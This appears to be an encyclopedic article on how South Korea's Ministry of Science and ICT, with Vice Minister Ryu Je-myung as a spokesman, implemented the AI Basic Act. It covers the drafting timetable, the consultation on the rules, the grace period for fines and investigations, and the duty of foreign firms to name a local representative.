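# Ryu Je-myung's statements on implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act

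## The law, its detailed rules and Ryu's office

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Between those dates, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) had to write the detailed rules, which companies needed in order to know exactly what the law required of them. Ryu Je-myung (류제명, also written Jemyung Ryu), who became the ministry's Second Vice Minister in June 2025, spoke for it during that work. The ministry's approach was to set a timetable for the rules, wait before fining or investigating companies, and follow a policy of "minimum regulation", which meant keeping the new duties to what the Act required.

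### What kind of law it is

Korean legislators use a "basic act" (기본법) to set the aims, institutions and main principles for a whole field of policy, and leave much of the detail to later rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" in its English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), so the AI Basic Act is also called the AI Framework Act.

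The first bill dates from July 2020. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed in Plenary*, the Assembly merged 19 bills into the version it passed, by agreement between the parties. The government promulgated the Act (officially published it as law) on 21 January 2025, as Law No. 20676. CSET's introduction gives January 2025 as the date of passage, but that is when the Act was promulgated. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister at the time, promised to move quickly on the detailed rules under the Act.

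The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry, but more of its articles deal with promotion. The official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which includes amendments up to January 2026, has 46 articles. Seventeen of them form a chapter on developing the technology and the industry, including support for training data, start-ups, data centres and foreign expansion. Six, Articles 31 to 36, contain the main duties of companies. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an overview for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, notes that Korean lawmakers like to describe the Act as 80 to 90 per cent promotion. That figure is right only if everything that isn't a duty counts as promotion, including the definitions and the penalties. If only the 17 articles in the chapter on technology and industry count, promotion makes up a bit over a third of the articles.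 Counting articles is a crude measure, though, since a single duty can matter more to a company than a dozen support programmes.

Two amendments in 2026 added to the promotional side of the Act. Since 21 July, public institutions have had to consider AI products and services first, and the state has had a basis for helping people whom AI might leave behind, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Another amendment, passed in October, requires training data built with government money to go to AI Hub, a public data platform, as 이 (2026) reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. More changes are likely. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which sits under the president, decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones. The exception is defence and national security, which lie outside the Act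 and will get their own legislation, 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

### What companies must do

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that build someone else's AI into their own product. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* gives the example of an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot. A firm does not become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with AI.

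Article 31, on transparency, requires companies that offer products or services using generative AI or high-impact AI to tell users in advance that they run on AI. Companies must also label what generative AI produces. If the output is sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from the real thing, the notice or label must be clearer. The notice can appear in the terms of use, in a manual or on the screen, and the label can be visible to people or readable only by machines. Companies are exempt when the use of AI is already obvious or stays inside the company.

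Article 32 sets safety rules only for very powerful models. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and must have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. The Act doesn't define "very powerful" with a number, but the enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the Act, this means the total computation used to train the model. Lee's overview mistakenly treats it as a measure of a computer's speed.

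High-impact AI is the subject of Articles 33 to 35. A system belongs in this class if it operates in one of the fields on the Act's list and could seriously affect human life, safety or basic rights. The list has ten named fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- decisions about individuals such as hiring and loans
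- transport
- public-sector decisions that affect citizens
- student assessment in schools

An eleventh entry lets the government add further fields by decree. Before launch, a company must check whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry for official confirmation if it can't tell. If the product is high-impact, the company needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the system's results as far as the technology permits, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of all this. Lee reports that under the decree it must also post its risk plan, its user protections and the contact details of the person in charge on its website. The company must make an effort to assess the system's effects on basic rights, a weaker requirement than a plain obligation. If a system is both very powerful and high-impact, both sets of duties apply.

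Under Article 36, a foreign company that has no address or office in Korea and meets the decree's size criteria must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government.

### What the ministry can fine

Article 43 allows an administrative fine (과태료) of up to 30 million won, or about US$20,000, for a company that fails to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on AI, fails to appoint a domestic representative when it has to, or disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. The fine is not a criminal punishment.

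A missing label on AI-generated content is not among the three, and neither is a breach of the safety or high-impact duties. For those, the ministry must first open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40, establish the violation and order the company to correct it. It can fine the company only if the company ignores the order. Lee's overview omits these steps when discussing Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones, and describes xAI as facing the fine simply for leaving off the label. The overview also lists four grounds for a fine, but one of them, the leaking of confidential information by committee members, falls under Article 42, a criminal provision that has little to do with how companies run their products.

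The maximum fine of 30 million won is low by international standards. Lee compares it with the European Union's AI Act, whose maximum of €35 million is roughly two thousand times as much, and argues that 30 million won would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. Lee seems right about the fine itself. But an order to stop could cost a large company far more than the fine for disobeying it, so the power to investigate probably matters more than one would guess from the maximum fine. The ministry has held back on both fines and investigations since the Act took effect.

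### How a Korean law gets its details

Below an act of the National Assembly stand several kinds of rule, and they bind companies to very different degrees.

The first of the detailed rules is the enforcement decree (시행령), which the president issues. The Constitution allows such decrees on matters that an act specifically delegates and on whatever is needed to carry out the act. In practice, the responsible ministry writes the text, the Ministry of Government Legislation reviews it, the cabinet deliberates on it and the president signs it, without a vote in the Assembly. Once in force, a decree binds companies just as the act does, but it cannot create duties that have no basis in the act, and a court can refuse to apply a decree that exceeds this limit.

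The minister alone can issue a public notice (고시). If an act or decree leaves a particular point for the minister to settle, Korean courts treat the notice on that point as binding on companies as well as the ministry's own officials. Otherwise, it binds only the officials. The AI Basic Act leaves several such points to the minister. For example, the Act creates the safety duty, the decree sets the computing threshold, and a notice specifies how operators must carry out the duty and report the results.

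Guidelines have no legal force. They explain how the ministry interprets the rules and give worked examples, but a court can disagree with them. Companies follow them anyway because the ministry that writes them also conducts the investigations and imposes the fines. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, found that eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure about labelling and the test for high-impact AI, even though the detailed guidelines were already out. By then, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duty.

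Before a decree goes to the cabinet, the ministry must publish the draft and take comments from anyone, normally for at least 40 days. This stage (입법예고) gives companies and civil society groups a formal chance to object to a specific text. The ministry must consider their comments and tell them how it handled them, but it need not agree. Any earlier consultation is at the ministry's discretion. The comment period for the AI Basic Act's decree opened on 12 November 2025, ten weeks before the law took effect.

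For most of 2025, a company could not tell from the Act whether its model crossed the computing threshold or whether, if foreign, it was large enough to need a representative in Seoul. It had to plan, and perhaps hire, based on what officials said. Their statements were not binding, but they were among the best evidence available because they came from the people writing the detailed rules.

Officials could credibly promise only what the ministry had the power to deliver. The ministry controlled the drafting of the decree, subject to the cabinet and the president, as well as the notices, the guidelines and, to a large extent, its own use of fines and investigations. Only the Assembly could move the date on which the Act took effect, remove a duty or change the 30 million won ceiling on fines.

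### The Second Vice Minister

MSIT has two vice ministers. The first handles science and technology policy and the second handles information and communications technology, as Daum's *Yoon appoints new vice science ministers* (2024) describes. The second vice minister's portfolio includes telecommunications networks, digital security and AI, so the AI Basic Act falls under that office. Financial News' *[Profile] Gu Hyeok-chae, 1st Vice Minister of Ministry of Science and ICT* (2025) records the appointment of Ryu's counterpart, Gu Hyeok-chae, on 13 July 2025.

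President Lee Jae-myung, who had taken office that month, appointed Ryu to the post on 29 June 2025, two weeks before Gu took up his. The Assembly had passed the Act six months earlier, but its detailed rules were still unfinished. According to Asia Business Daily's *[Profile] Ryu Jemyung Appointed as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, the presidential spokesperson, Kang Yoo-jung, said Ryu was the right person to work on AI policy with Bae Kyung-hoon, then the nominee for minister, and Ha Jung-woo, the president's chief adviser on AI. Kang also expected him to help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, an industrial goal rather than a regulatory one.

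He is a career official with experience in both AI policy and law. In 2021 he was the ministry's director general for AI policy. From August 2022, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Je Myung Ryu*, he ran the office behind the previous government's "digital platform government" programme, whose aims included bringing AI into administrative work. He had earlier headed the legal affairs team at the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and later directed regulatory reform and legal affairs at the science ministry's predecessor.

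Ryu's superior is Bae, who trained in computer vision and came to government from the private sector. BMBWF's *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), from the Austrian science ministry, dates his term as minister from 2025, and he now also holds the rank of deputy prime minister. The minister has the power to issue notices under the Act, while a vice minister has no rule-making power of his own. Ryu's descriptions of the coming rules were therefore descriptions of the ministry's plans, which Bae or the cabinet could still change.

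Ryu was still in office on 29 September 2026, when he spoke in Bae's place at Yonsei University in Seoul, according to *류제명 차관 "내년 SW중심대학 AI중심대학 전면 전환"* (방, 2026). Bae was still minister on 2 December 2026, according to *배 부총리 "일반인도 해킹 시대...고도화 방어 대책 필요"* (박, 2026), but there is no equally recent confirmation that Ryu remained in office.

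## What Ryu said about the timetable and consultation

Ryu spoke to reporters about the timetable on 8 August 2025, less than six weeks after his appointment and 167 days before the Act took effect. He was at the National Assembly for a seminar on the Act, organised by the Korea Legislation Research Institute and others, where he gave a congratulatory speech. According to Asia Business Daily's *Jemyung Ryu, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, he said work on the subordinate regulations (the enforcement decree and its notices and guidelines) was "almost complete". "We will soon disclose the subordinate regulations and collect public feedback," he added.

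In the speech, Ryu spoke more generally, saying the ministry was speeding up its work so that the rules would fully carry out the Act's intent. Of the aims he named, only laying a foundation for the public to use AI with trust has much to do with protecting people. The others were to develop the Korean AI industry and its technology and to encourage private investment.

He gave no date for the release. There was speculation at the time that the rules would come out before the end of August, but Ryu is not on record as promising that. Asia Business Daily also listed what the ministry was preparing, without attributing the list to him:

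- the enforcement decree
- guidelines with criteria for high-impact AI and examples of it
- a notice and guidelines on the duties of high-impact AI operators
- a notice and guidelines on the safety duty
- guidelines on transparency
- guidelines on assessing how AI affects basic rights

That makes six kinds of rules but eight documents: one decree, two notices and five guidelines.

### The June target

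The ministry was already late when Ryu spoke. In April 2025 it planned to finalise the decree by the end of June and release the notices and guidelines with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. It repeated the June date to the new government's National Policy Planning Committee, then postponed the release because of "internal coordination and other reasons", the newspaper reported in August.

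How late the ministry was depends on what it had promised for June. Lee describes the June target as a date for publishing drafts for comment, in which case the ministry was ten weeks late. If the target was a finished decree, as stated in the April report, it was more than six months late. Ryu can hardly be blamed for missing the June date, since he took up his post on 29 June, one day before the deadline.

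The ministry had been consulting throughout, but by invitation. In spring 2025 its officials met separately with policy heads from OpenAI and Google and with the Business Software Alliance, which represents about 70 software companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Bizhankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the "Ambiguous" AI Framework Act* reports that these industry representatives asked what the rules would say about protecting users and what exactly "high-impact AI" meant. Small firms and startups had a separate meeting in April, where some were already arguing about the wording of a draft decree, five months before the public had any text to discuss.

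### From "almost complete" to the final rules

The ministry presented its draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September, 31 days after Ryu's remark. An official said a task force of more than 80 outside experts had worked on the rules and the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry now planned to take comments in September, open the formal comment period in October and enact the decree by the end of the year.

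The notices and guidelines followed on 17 September. Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director for AI policy, explained them at a briefing in Seoul. The ministry wanted feedback by the end of the month, less than two weeks later. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* adds that the ministry planned to publish the final guidelines by the end of the year.

| Date | Step | Days until the Act took effect |
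|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Earlier target for the rules | 206 |
| 8 August | Ryu describes the rules as "almost complete" | 167 |
| 8 September | First draft of the decree | 136 |
| 17 September | Draft notices and guidelines | 127 |
| 12 November | Formal draft of the decree, comment period opens | 71 |
| 22 December | Comment period closes | 31 |
| 24 December | Ministry names the five most contested issues | 29 |
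| 21 January 2026 | Ministry confirms the start for the next day | 1 |

"Almost complete" was a fair description of the package. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the press release for the formal draft in November, lists one decree, two notices and five guidelines among the drafts then online, the same numbers as in the August list. The wording was less settled. When the Business Software Alliance commented on the formal draft on 22 December, it restated the concerns it had sent the ministry in October and addressed additional duties that it described as newly introduced. A company that had started preparing from the September text therefore had to redo some of its work.

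The September deadline for reactions was flexible. The Business Software Alliance dated its first submission 2 October, and CCIA (2025), a trade association of US technology companies, wrote that month with "serious concerns" about the text and some procedural points. The ministry kept taking comments on all eight drafts, through a public agency's website, until 21 January 2026. This gave people more time to respond, but it also meant that the guidelines, which companies needed for the practical details, were still open to comment the day before the law took effect.

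### What the comments could change

The formal comment period opened on 12 November, not in October, and ran for 40 days. The law's start date was 71 days after the formal draft and 31 days after comments closed. In those 31 days the ministry had to read the submissions, revise the text and take it through the remaining stages. A mid-December editorial in Financial News, *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), pointed out that the Ministry of Government Legislation and the Regulatory Reform Committee had yet to review the decree, so companies would see the final version only just before they had to obey it.

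Bae, the minister, had promised to "faithfully reflect various voices from the field", according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. On 24 December, two days after the period closed, the ministry named the five issues that had drawn the most comments and requests for changes: who counts as an AI business, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties of its operators. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reports that the ministry would make only minor amendments to the decree and try to include as many of the main points as possible in the notices and guidelines.

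Two days is very little time to weigh objections to five central parts of a decree. But the ministry had been collecting comments since September, and much of what arrived in December probably repeated them. It also said the November draft already took account of the earlier comments. Still, anyone who saved their arguments for the formal period, the one the law provides for, was commenting on a text the ministry no longer had time to rework. Moving their points into the guidelines was a real concession, but a weaker one than changing the decree, because guidelines don't bind a court.

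At the August seminar, Wonjun Jeong, who heads the AI legislation team at the Korea Legislation Research Institute, argued that the criteria for high-impact AI belonged in legislation and not just in guidelines, because they determine whether the Act's duties apply at all. The November draft partly met his objection by putting the general factors, such as the field of use and the severity and frequency of the risk, into the decree. The ministry still had to settle the criteria for each sector with the other ministries concerned.

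The ministry kept Ryu's promise in the literal sense. It published the drafts within six weeks and took comments on them for four months. But the disclosure came too late to help companies plan, mostly because of time lost before August. If the September drafts had appeared in June, the ministry could have held the same two rounds of comments and finished the decree in the autumn. Lee judges the 2025 preparations "insufficient", partly because of the missed June date. That seems right about the timing but a bit harsh on the consultation, which was long even if it left little room for changes at the end.

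MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) reports that on 21 January 2026 the ministry confirmed the Act would take full effect the next day, along with the decree and the rules below it.

### Ryu's other meetings with industry

Ryu talked about listening to companies on several other occasions, but his reported remarks there were not about the Act.

On 8 July 2025, early in his term, Ryu visited two trade associations, one for AI and software companies and one for information security firms. Participants at the first meeting, including Naver Cloud, LG AI Research and the chip designer FuriosaAI, asked for better regulation, as well as infrastructure and training. Ryu replied that the ministry would "incorporate the vivid voices from the field into our policies", according to Asia Business Daily's *Accelerating Top 3 AI Power*. The ministry announced that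 it would hold such meetings weekly. The second came 16 days later, on 24 July, when Ryu met professors and company representatives at the AI firm VAIV Company. Financial News' *Ryu Jemyung, Second Vice Minister of Ministry of Science and ICT* (2025) reports that he promised to keep listening to views on how to train and recruit AI specialists.

Ryu met seven young AI startups at Konkuk University in Seoul on 23 December, the day after the comment period closed. The founders described their difficulties and suggested support measures. Ryu praised their creativity and promised "broad support", Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung Holds Meeting with Young AI Startups* reports. The law was 30 days from taking effect, but the report includes no comment from him on what the decree would require of such firms.

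Other people did most of the public explaining of the Act. Kim gave the September briefing. According to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, Bae answered questions about the burden on startups at the 29 October parliamentary audit, the National Assembly's yearly questioning of the ministry. Ryu's August statement matters because he made it before the ministry had published a draft.

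### Time to prepare

At the seminar where Ryu spoke, Sunmin Park, an executive director of Google Korea, criticized the timetable. Park said that even if the details arrived in August, companies would have only four months left, while cloud businesses were thought to need at least a year. Park was worried about contracts as well as compliance. Cloud providers sell computing and AI tools to companies that build their own services on them, so they have to agree with each customer on who will label what and who will keep which records.

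Google stood to benefit from more time, and Park did not say how the year would be spent. Companies could begin some of the work from the Act alone, which had been public since January 2025. But the exceptions to labelling and the list of what an operator must publish were still to come, and contracts are hard to write before the extent of the duties is known. A cloud firm that needed a year would have been ready in September 2026 if it started from the September drafts, or in November if it waited for the formal draft.

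Small firms were less prepared, at least by their own account. On 3 December 2025 Startup Alliance, a support organisation for startups, published a survey of 101 AI startups. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that 98 per cent had no system in place for complying with the Act. According to Financial News, half of the respondents did not know what the law contained, and the rest knew of it but said their response was inadequate.

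The 98 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks that the rules came too late, though people have used it that way. A late decree cannot explain why half the firms did not know the content of an act that had been public for most of a year, although a small firm might reasonably put off reading a law until the details exist. Startup Alliance also surveyed 101 AI startups online from 10 to 19 September about government AI policy in general, and the December figures may come from the same firms in the same ten days. If so, the firms were answering just as the first drafts came out, and some will have learned more since. In his report on that survey, 이지영 warned of a gap in practice if the detailed rules did not follow the Act quickly.

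Founders and startup groups were still worried at a National Assembly round table on 6 January 2026, 16 days before the law took effect. They complained more about the law's wording than its start date. Jung Jieun, who runs KODIT, said it was very hard to tell when a partly edited work counts as AI-generated. More time would not have helped her much without a clearer rule. Hwang Jeonga, the ruling-party lawmaker who hosted the event with Startup Alliance, acknowledged "still concerns in the field", according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*.

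The ministry responded by keeping the date but easing the transition. In November it said that a grace period of at least a year before fines would give companies time to prepare. It also planned a help centre for questions about the law, expert advice, and funding towards the cost of verification, certification and impact assessments. On 28 January 2026, six days after the law took effect, Lee Jinsu, the ministry's director general for AI policy planning, repeated the point about preparation time to more than 200 founders and employees of AI startups in Seoul. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Promotion Over Regulation"... Government Engages Startups as AI Basic Act Takes Effect*, an official from the Ministry of SMEs and Startups acknowledged at the same event that startups immediately subject to the law might feel burdened.

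This gave Park's cloud companies roughly the year they had asked for, but only for fines. It helped less with their contracts, because the duties applied from the first day and a customer can insist on them even if the ministry isn't fining anyone. Only a later start date would have solved that problem. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, according to Lee, but the Assembly did not change the date.

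The decree's next revision moved even faster. The ministry opened it for comment on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring it into force 61 days later, on 21 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Companies had less reason to mind this time, because the changes included adding farm workers and women returning from career breaks to the groups the state considers vulnerable to being left behind by AI.

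## The delay of fines and investigations

Companies have had to obey the AI Basic Act since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has said it will generally not fine or investigate violators for at least a year. It calls this a grace period, or guidance period (계도기간). When the plan began in June 2025, it delayed only fines. The ministry later extended the delay to investigations, after startups had complained for months that a single inspection could ruin them.

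### Why companies feared an investigation

Under Article 40, officials can demand material from a company, enter its premises and inspect its books. Lawmakers added this power when they merged the earlier bills, and it drew objections before the Act passed, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

A complaint is enough to start an investigation. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* describes a concern raised at a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025 that a company could trigger an inspection of a rival by filing a false report. Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, acknowledged the ministry's promise to use the power sparingly but asked it to ensure that companies' rights were not harmed. Two months later, a startup representative told the ministry that a malicious complaint would take up staff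 and time at a firm without in-house lawyers and could destroy it "in an instant", Asia Business Daily reported.

The Ministry of Science and ICT offered to write exceptions into the enforcement decree. The startups wanted to see the criteria, because an undefined exception leaves the decision to whichever official handles the case. The ministry's November 2025 draft lets it decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if the person complaining has an improper purpose. Only the second ground helps a startup with a hostile rival, and an official still has to judge the purpose. Under the first, a company may avoid an inspection, but the ministry can presumably go straight to an order. Unlike the grace period, these exceptions have no end date.

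### How the grace period grew

The proposal to delay fines first appeared in a report the ministry gave to the new president's planning committee in June 2025. *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025) describes a copy of the report. The ministry proposed suspending the fines for some time, which it expected to have a similar effect to delaying the provision itself.

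Bae went further at his confirmation hearing as minister on 14 July. *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Yoo, 2025) reports that, answering a lawmaker, he backed revising the Act to suspend the provision on fines before it took effect. The revision, which would have needed a vote in the Assembly, did not happen, and the ministry instead delayed the fines by its own decision.

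Asia Business Daily's *Subordinate Regulations for AI Basic Act to Be Disclosed Soon* reports that people at the 8 August seminar wanted to know whether the ministry would relax the power to inspect and fine companies. Ryu's reported remarks there mention neither inspections nor fines, and he is not on record as discussing the grace period later. The public commitments came from Bae and from the ministry as a body.

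A month after the seminar, the ministry's first draft included a guidance period of undecided length. During this period, officials who found a violation would issue corrective orders and informal guidance instead of a fine, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reported that a minimum of one year was announced at the briefing of 17 September, eight weeks before the formal draft of 12 November, to which Lee dates it. In November, the ministry repeated the minimum and said it was still gathering opinions on the exact length and on how the period would work.

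According to Asia Business Daily's *Considering Grace Period for AI Basic Act Fact-Finding Authority*, Bae told the Assembly's audit on 29 October that startups felt "significant pressure" about investigations and that he was considering delaying them. When the ministry made its announcement two weeks later, it still promised a grace period only for fines. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that by 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, the government had confirmed a grace period of at least a year for both fines and investigations.

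According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry has deferred corrective orders as well as fines. In September, the ministry had planned to issue those orders in place of fines. Within seven months, its plan to suspend fines had expanded into a pause in nearly all enforcement.

### What still applies

In an August 2026 column on high-impact AI, the lawyer 이 warned companies that the government had deferred only the sanction and that their obligations still applied. For instance, a company must still check before launch whether its product is high-impact. 이 advised companies to keep their reasons on file even if the answer is no, because otherwise they can't later prove that they checked.

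The ministry will still investigate during the grace period in "extremely exceptional cases", such as serious social problems including deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking*. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the same exception for fines. Because deaths and human rights violations are only examples, the ministry has a lot of room to decide what is serious enough.

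The grace period has a thin legal basis. In its November announcement, the ministry went through the draft decree article by article, and the grace period was not among the provisions. Instead, the ministry said it planned to "operate" one. The grace period therefore seems to rest on the ministry's discretion over when to use its own powers. This made it quick to arrange, but the ministry can also narrow or end it without asking the Assembly.

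The European Union instead delayed the duties themselves. It amended its AI Act to move the duties for high-risk systems used in hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, as 이 notes in the column on mapping a company's AI. A Korean company that sells hiring software already has such a duty, but does not yet face a penalty for breaking it.

This could also matter after the grace period. Korea's general law on administrative fines lets an authority impose one up to five years after a violation ends, so in principle the ministry could fine a company in 2027 for something it did in 2026. The ministry has given no sign of wanting to, and companies would feel cheated if it did, but suspending the provision by statute would have prevented such fines. The ministry was right in June 2025 that holding back fines would feel much like delaying the provision, but the two are quite different legally.

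In the meantime, companies can get free advice from the help desk, which the ministry runs through the Korea Software Industry Association. The desk does not rule on whether a product is high-impact. Under the November draft, formal confirmation from the ministry normally takes 30 days but can take 60. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the ministry also planned a task force to review the Act and its guidelines from February 2026.

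### A chatbot provider without a representative

The duty to name a domestic representative is a good place to see how the delay works, because it is among the few duties whose breach the ministry can fine without ordering a correction first. Under the decree now in force, a foreign company with no address or office in Korea needs a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$660 million) in the previous year
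- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
- a fine for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation

The last condition is narrower than in the November draft, which covered any company asked for material after an incident involving its AI service. It now covers only companies that have been fined, so hardly any company can fall under it while the ministry isn't fining anyone.

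Suppose a foreign company runs a chatbot that averaged 1.2 million daily users in Korea from October to December 2025. The company has no office in the country, and its revenue is below both limits. Its user count alone requires it to name a representative when the Act takes effect, but it doesn't name one.

| What the company does | During the grace period | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Names no representative | A violation, but normally no fine | A fine of up to 30 million won, with no order needed first |
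| Leaves the required label off AI-generated images | A violation, but normally no investigation or order | Investigation, then an order, then a fine if it ignores the order |
| Runs a chatbot that contributes to a user's death | The ministry can investigate under the exception | The ministry can investigate in the ordinary way |

If someone died, the ministry would want documents from a company abroad that had no representative in Seoul to receive the request. A representative is supposed to prevent this problem, but the grace period removes the penalty for not having one while the ministry is still getting to know the companies it oversees.

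After the grace period, the ministry would still have to show that the company met a threshold. Revenue may be in published accounts, but the company knows its number of daily users in Korea much better than the ministry does. A provider that meets only the user threshold would therefore be harder to fine than one with a trillion won in sales.

Even then the fine would be small. The maximum is 30 million won, which is 0.3 per cent of the 10 billion won threshold for AI revenue and 0.003 per cent of 1 trillion won. A company of that size has better reasons to comply, such as its reputation and its relations with the government. In September 2025 the ministry named OpenAI as one of the companies that would need a representative. OpenAI says it will comply, according to Digital Today.

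### One year or three

Industry had asked for a longer delay. At the February 2025 hearing, Park wanted the support measures to start at once and the regulatory parts phased in, with a grace period of two to three years. He argued that Korea was the first country to put such a law fully into effect and that starting with regulation would burden the whole industry.

Hwang Jeong-a, the ruling-party lawmaker, asked at the October audit for a delay of about three years for both fines and investigations, but only for ventures and startups. She cited the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on the risk to Korea's competitiveness. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), published a month earlier, praises the Act for uniting strategy, promotion and regulation in one law but objects to its "blunt regulatory mandates". Bae replied that he was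 considering delaying fines for more than one year so that companies could develop their AI businesses.

Hwang also proposed that companies get time to correct a violation before the ministry fines them. The Act already gives companies this time for most duties, so her proposal would have affected only the violations that the ministry can fine directly.

The ministry gave companies of every size a grace period of at least one year. That is less than Hwang wanted for startups and more than she had requested for large companies. A longer period for small firms alone would have addressed the complaint better, since they were the ones without legal teams. It would also have sacrificed less enforcement, because the companies with the most users would have faced the rules sooner.

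The words "at least" were also a compromise. They let the ministry extend the period without breaking a promise, but leave startups unsure whether they have one year or three.

### Whether a postponed fine deters anyone

Critics on the other side thought the delay would make the Act ineffective. The best-known example of this criticism is *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025), a privacy lawyer's opinion piece for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Min argues that the ministry removed the immediate threat that makes companies take a law seriously, and that a fine of 30 million won would be nominal even if the ministry imposed it. Min expected meaningful oversight of AI to come from the privacy law instead.

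Min's piece on the September 2025 draft describes a "multi-year" grace period but notes that the government had not yet fixed its length. The minimum turned out to be one year. The piece also quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", which is even blunter than the wording Yoo reported in June.

Min's two complaints partly conflict, because if a fine of 30 million won is too small to worry a large company, postponing it for a year makes little difference. An order to stop offering a service is a more serious threat, and in September the ministry still planned to issue such orders during the grace period. However, a company that ignored one would have paid no fine, so compliance would have depended on publicity and goodwill. The ministry later deferred the orders as well, which brought the final policy closer to Min's description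 than the draft had been.

The ministry justified the delay by arguing that the market needed time to adapt. Digital Today describes the aim as easing the regulatory shock and encouraging a soft landing. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* quotes an official named Kim, who defended the law to reporters on 20 January 2026 as a starting point: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." This is a fair defence of a transition, but it does not explain why a large company would use that time to prepare when the transition has no fixed end and the fine after it is small.

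The AI Basic Act's grace period has no deadline, but a new rule on local representatives under Korea's privacy law came with a six-month guidance period and a deadline of 2 April 2026. Digital Today reports that OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April. That is what one would expect if companies work to deadlines, but one company's timing is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have planned the change long before.

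Lee suggests replacing the grace period with a phased timetable and higher penalties. The ministry could phase enforcement on its own, for example by enforcing the duty to name a representative first and the high-impact duties a year later. Small firms would then have time to prepare, and large firms would know when enforcement begins. Only the Assembly can raise the fine, though, and none of the amendment bills described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) would raise it or change the grace period.

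### Enforcement in 2026

No fine or fact-finding investigation under the Act had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The ministry had promised to delay both, so the lack of reports is very little evidence of how well companies are complying.

The sexually explicit images that Grok produced in January were a plausible early test of the exception, since they fit the phrase "human rights violations" fairly well. There is no report that the ministry used its investigative power against xAI. If the ministry decided the case was not serious enough, the exception is very narrow.

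Help desk enquiries give a better idea of how companies spent the year. By September, the second most common subject, after transparency, was how to tell whether a system is high-impact, with 117 online enquiries, 조 reports. The two subjects made up 71 per cent of the total. Companies were asking about basic points, which a guidance period is meant to clarify. But 461 enquiries in eight months is fewer than 60 a month. Some firms will have gone to their own lawyers, and others have probably not started preparing.

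Fines go to the state, so ending the grace period would not compensate people harmed by an AI system. Jeong Junhwa of the National Assembly Research Service told a forum in Seoul on 16 November that the Act does too little about redress and compensation, according to ZDNet Korea. He wanted the government to work out how existing liability law and insurance could provide these.

The promised minimum delay ends on 22 January 2027. In July Lee left open whether it would be extended, and by early December the ministry had announced neither an extension nor a date for the first fines. With seven weeks left, a foreign provider that had put off naming a representative could not tell whether it had until January to name one or a year longer.

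## The policy of minimum regulation

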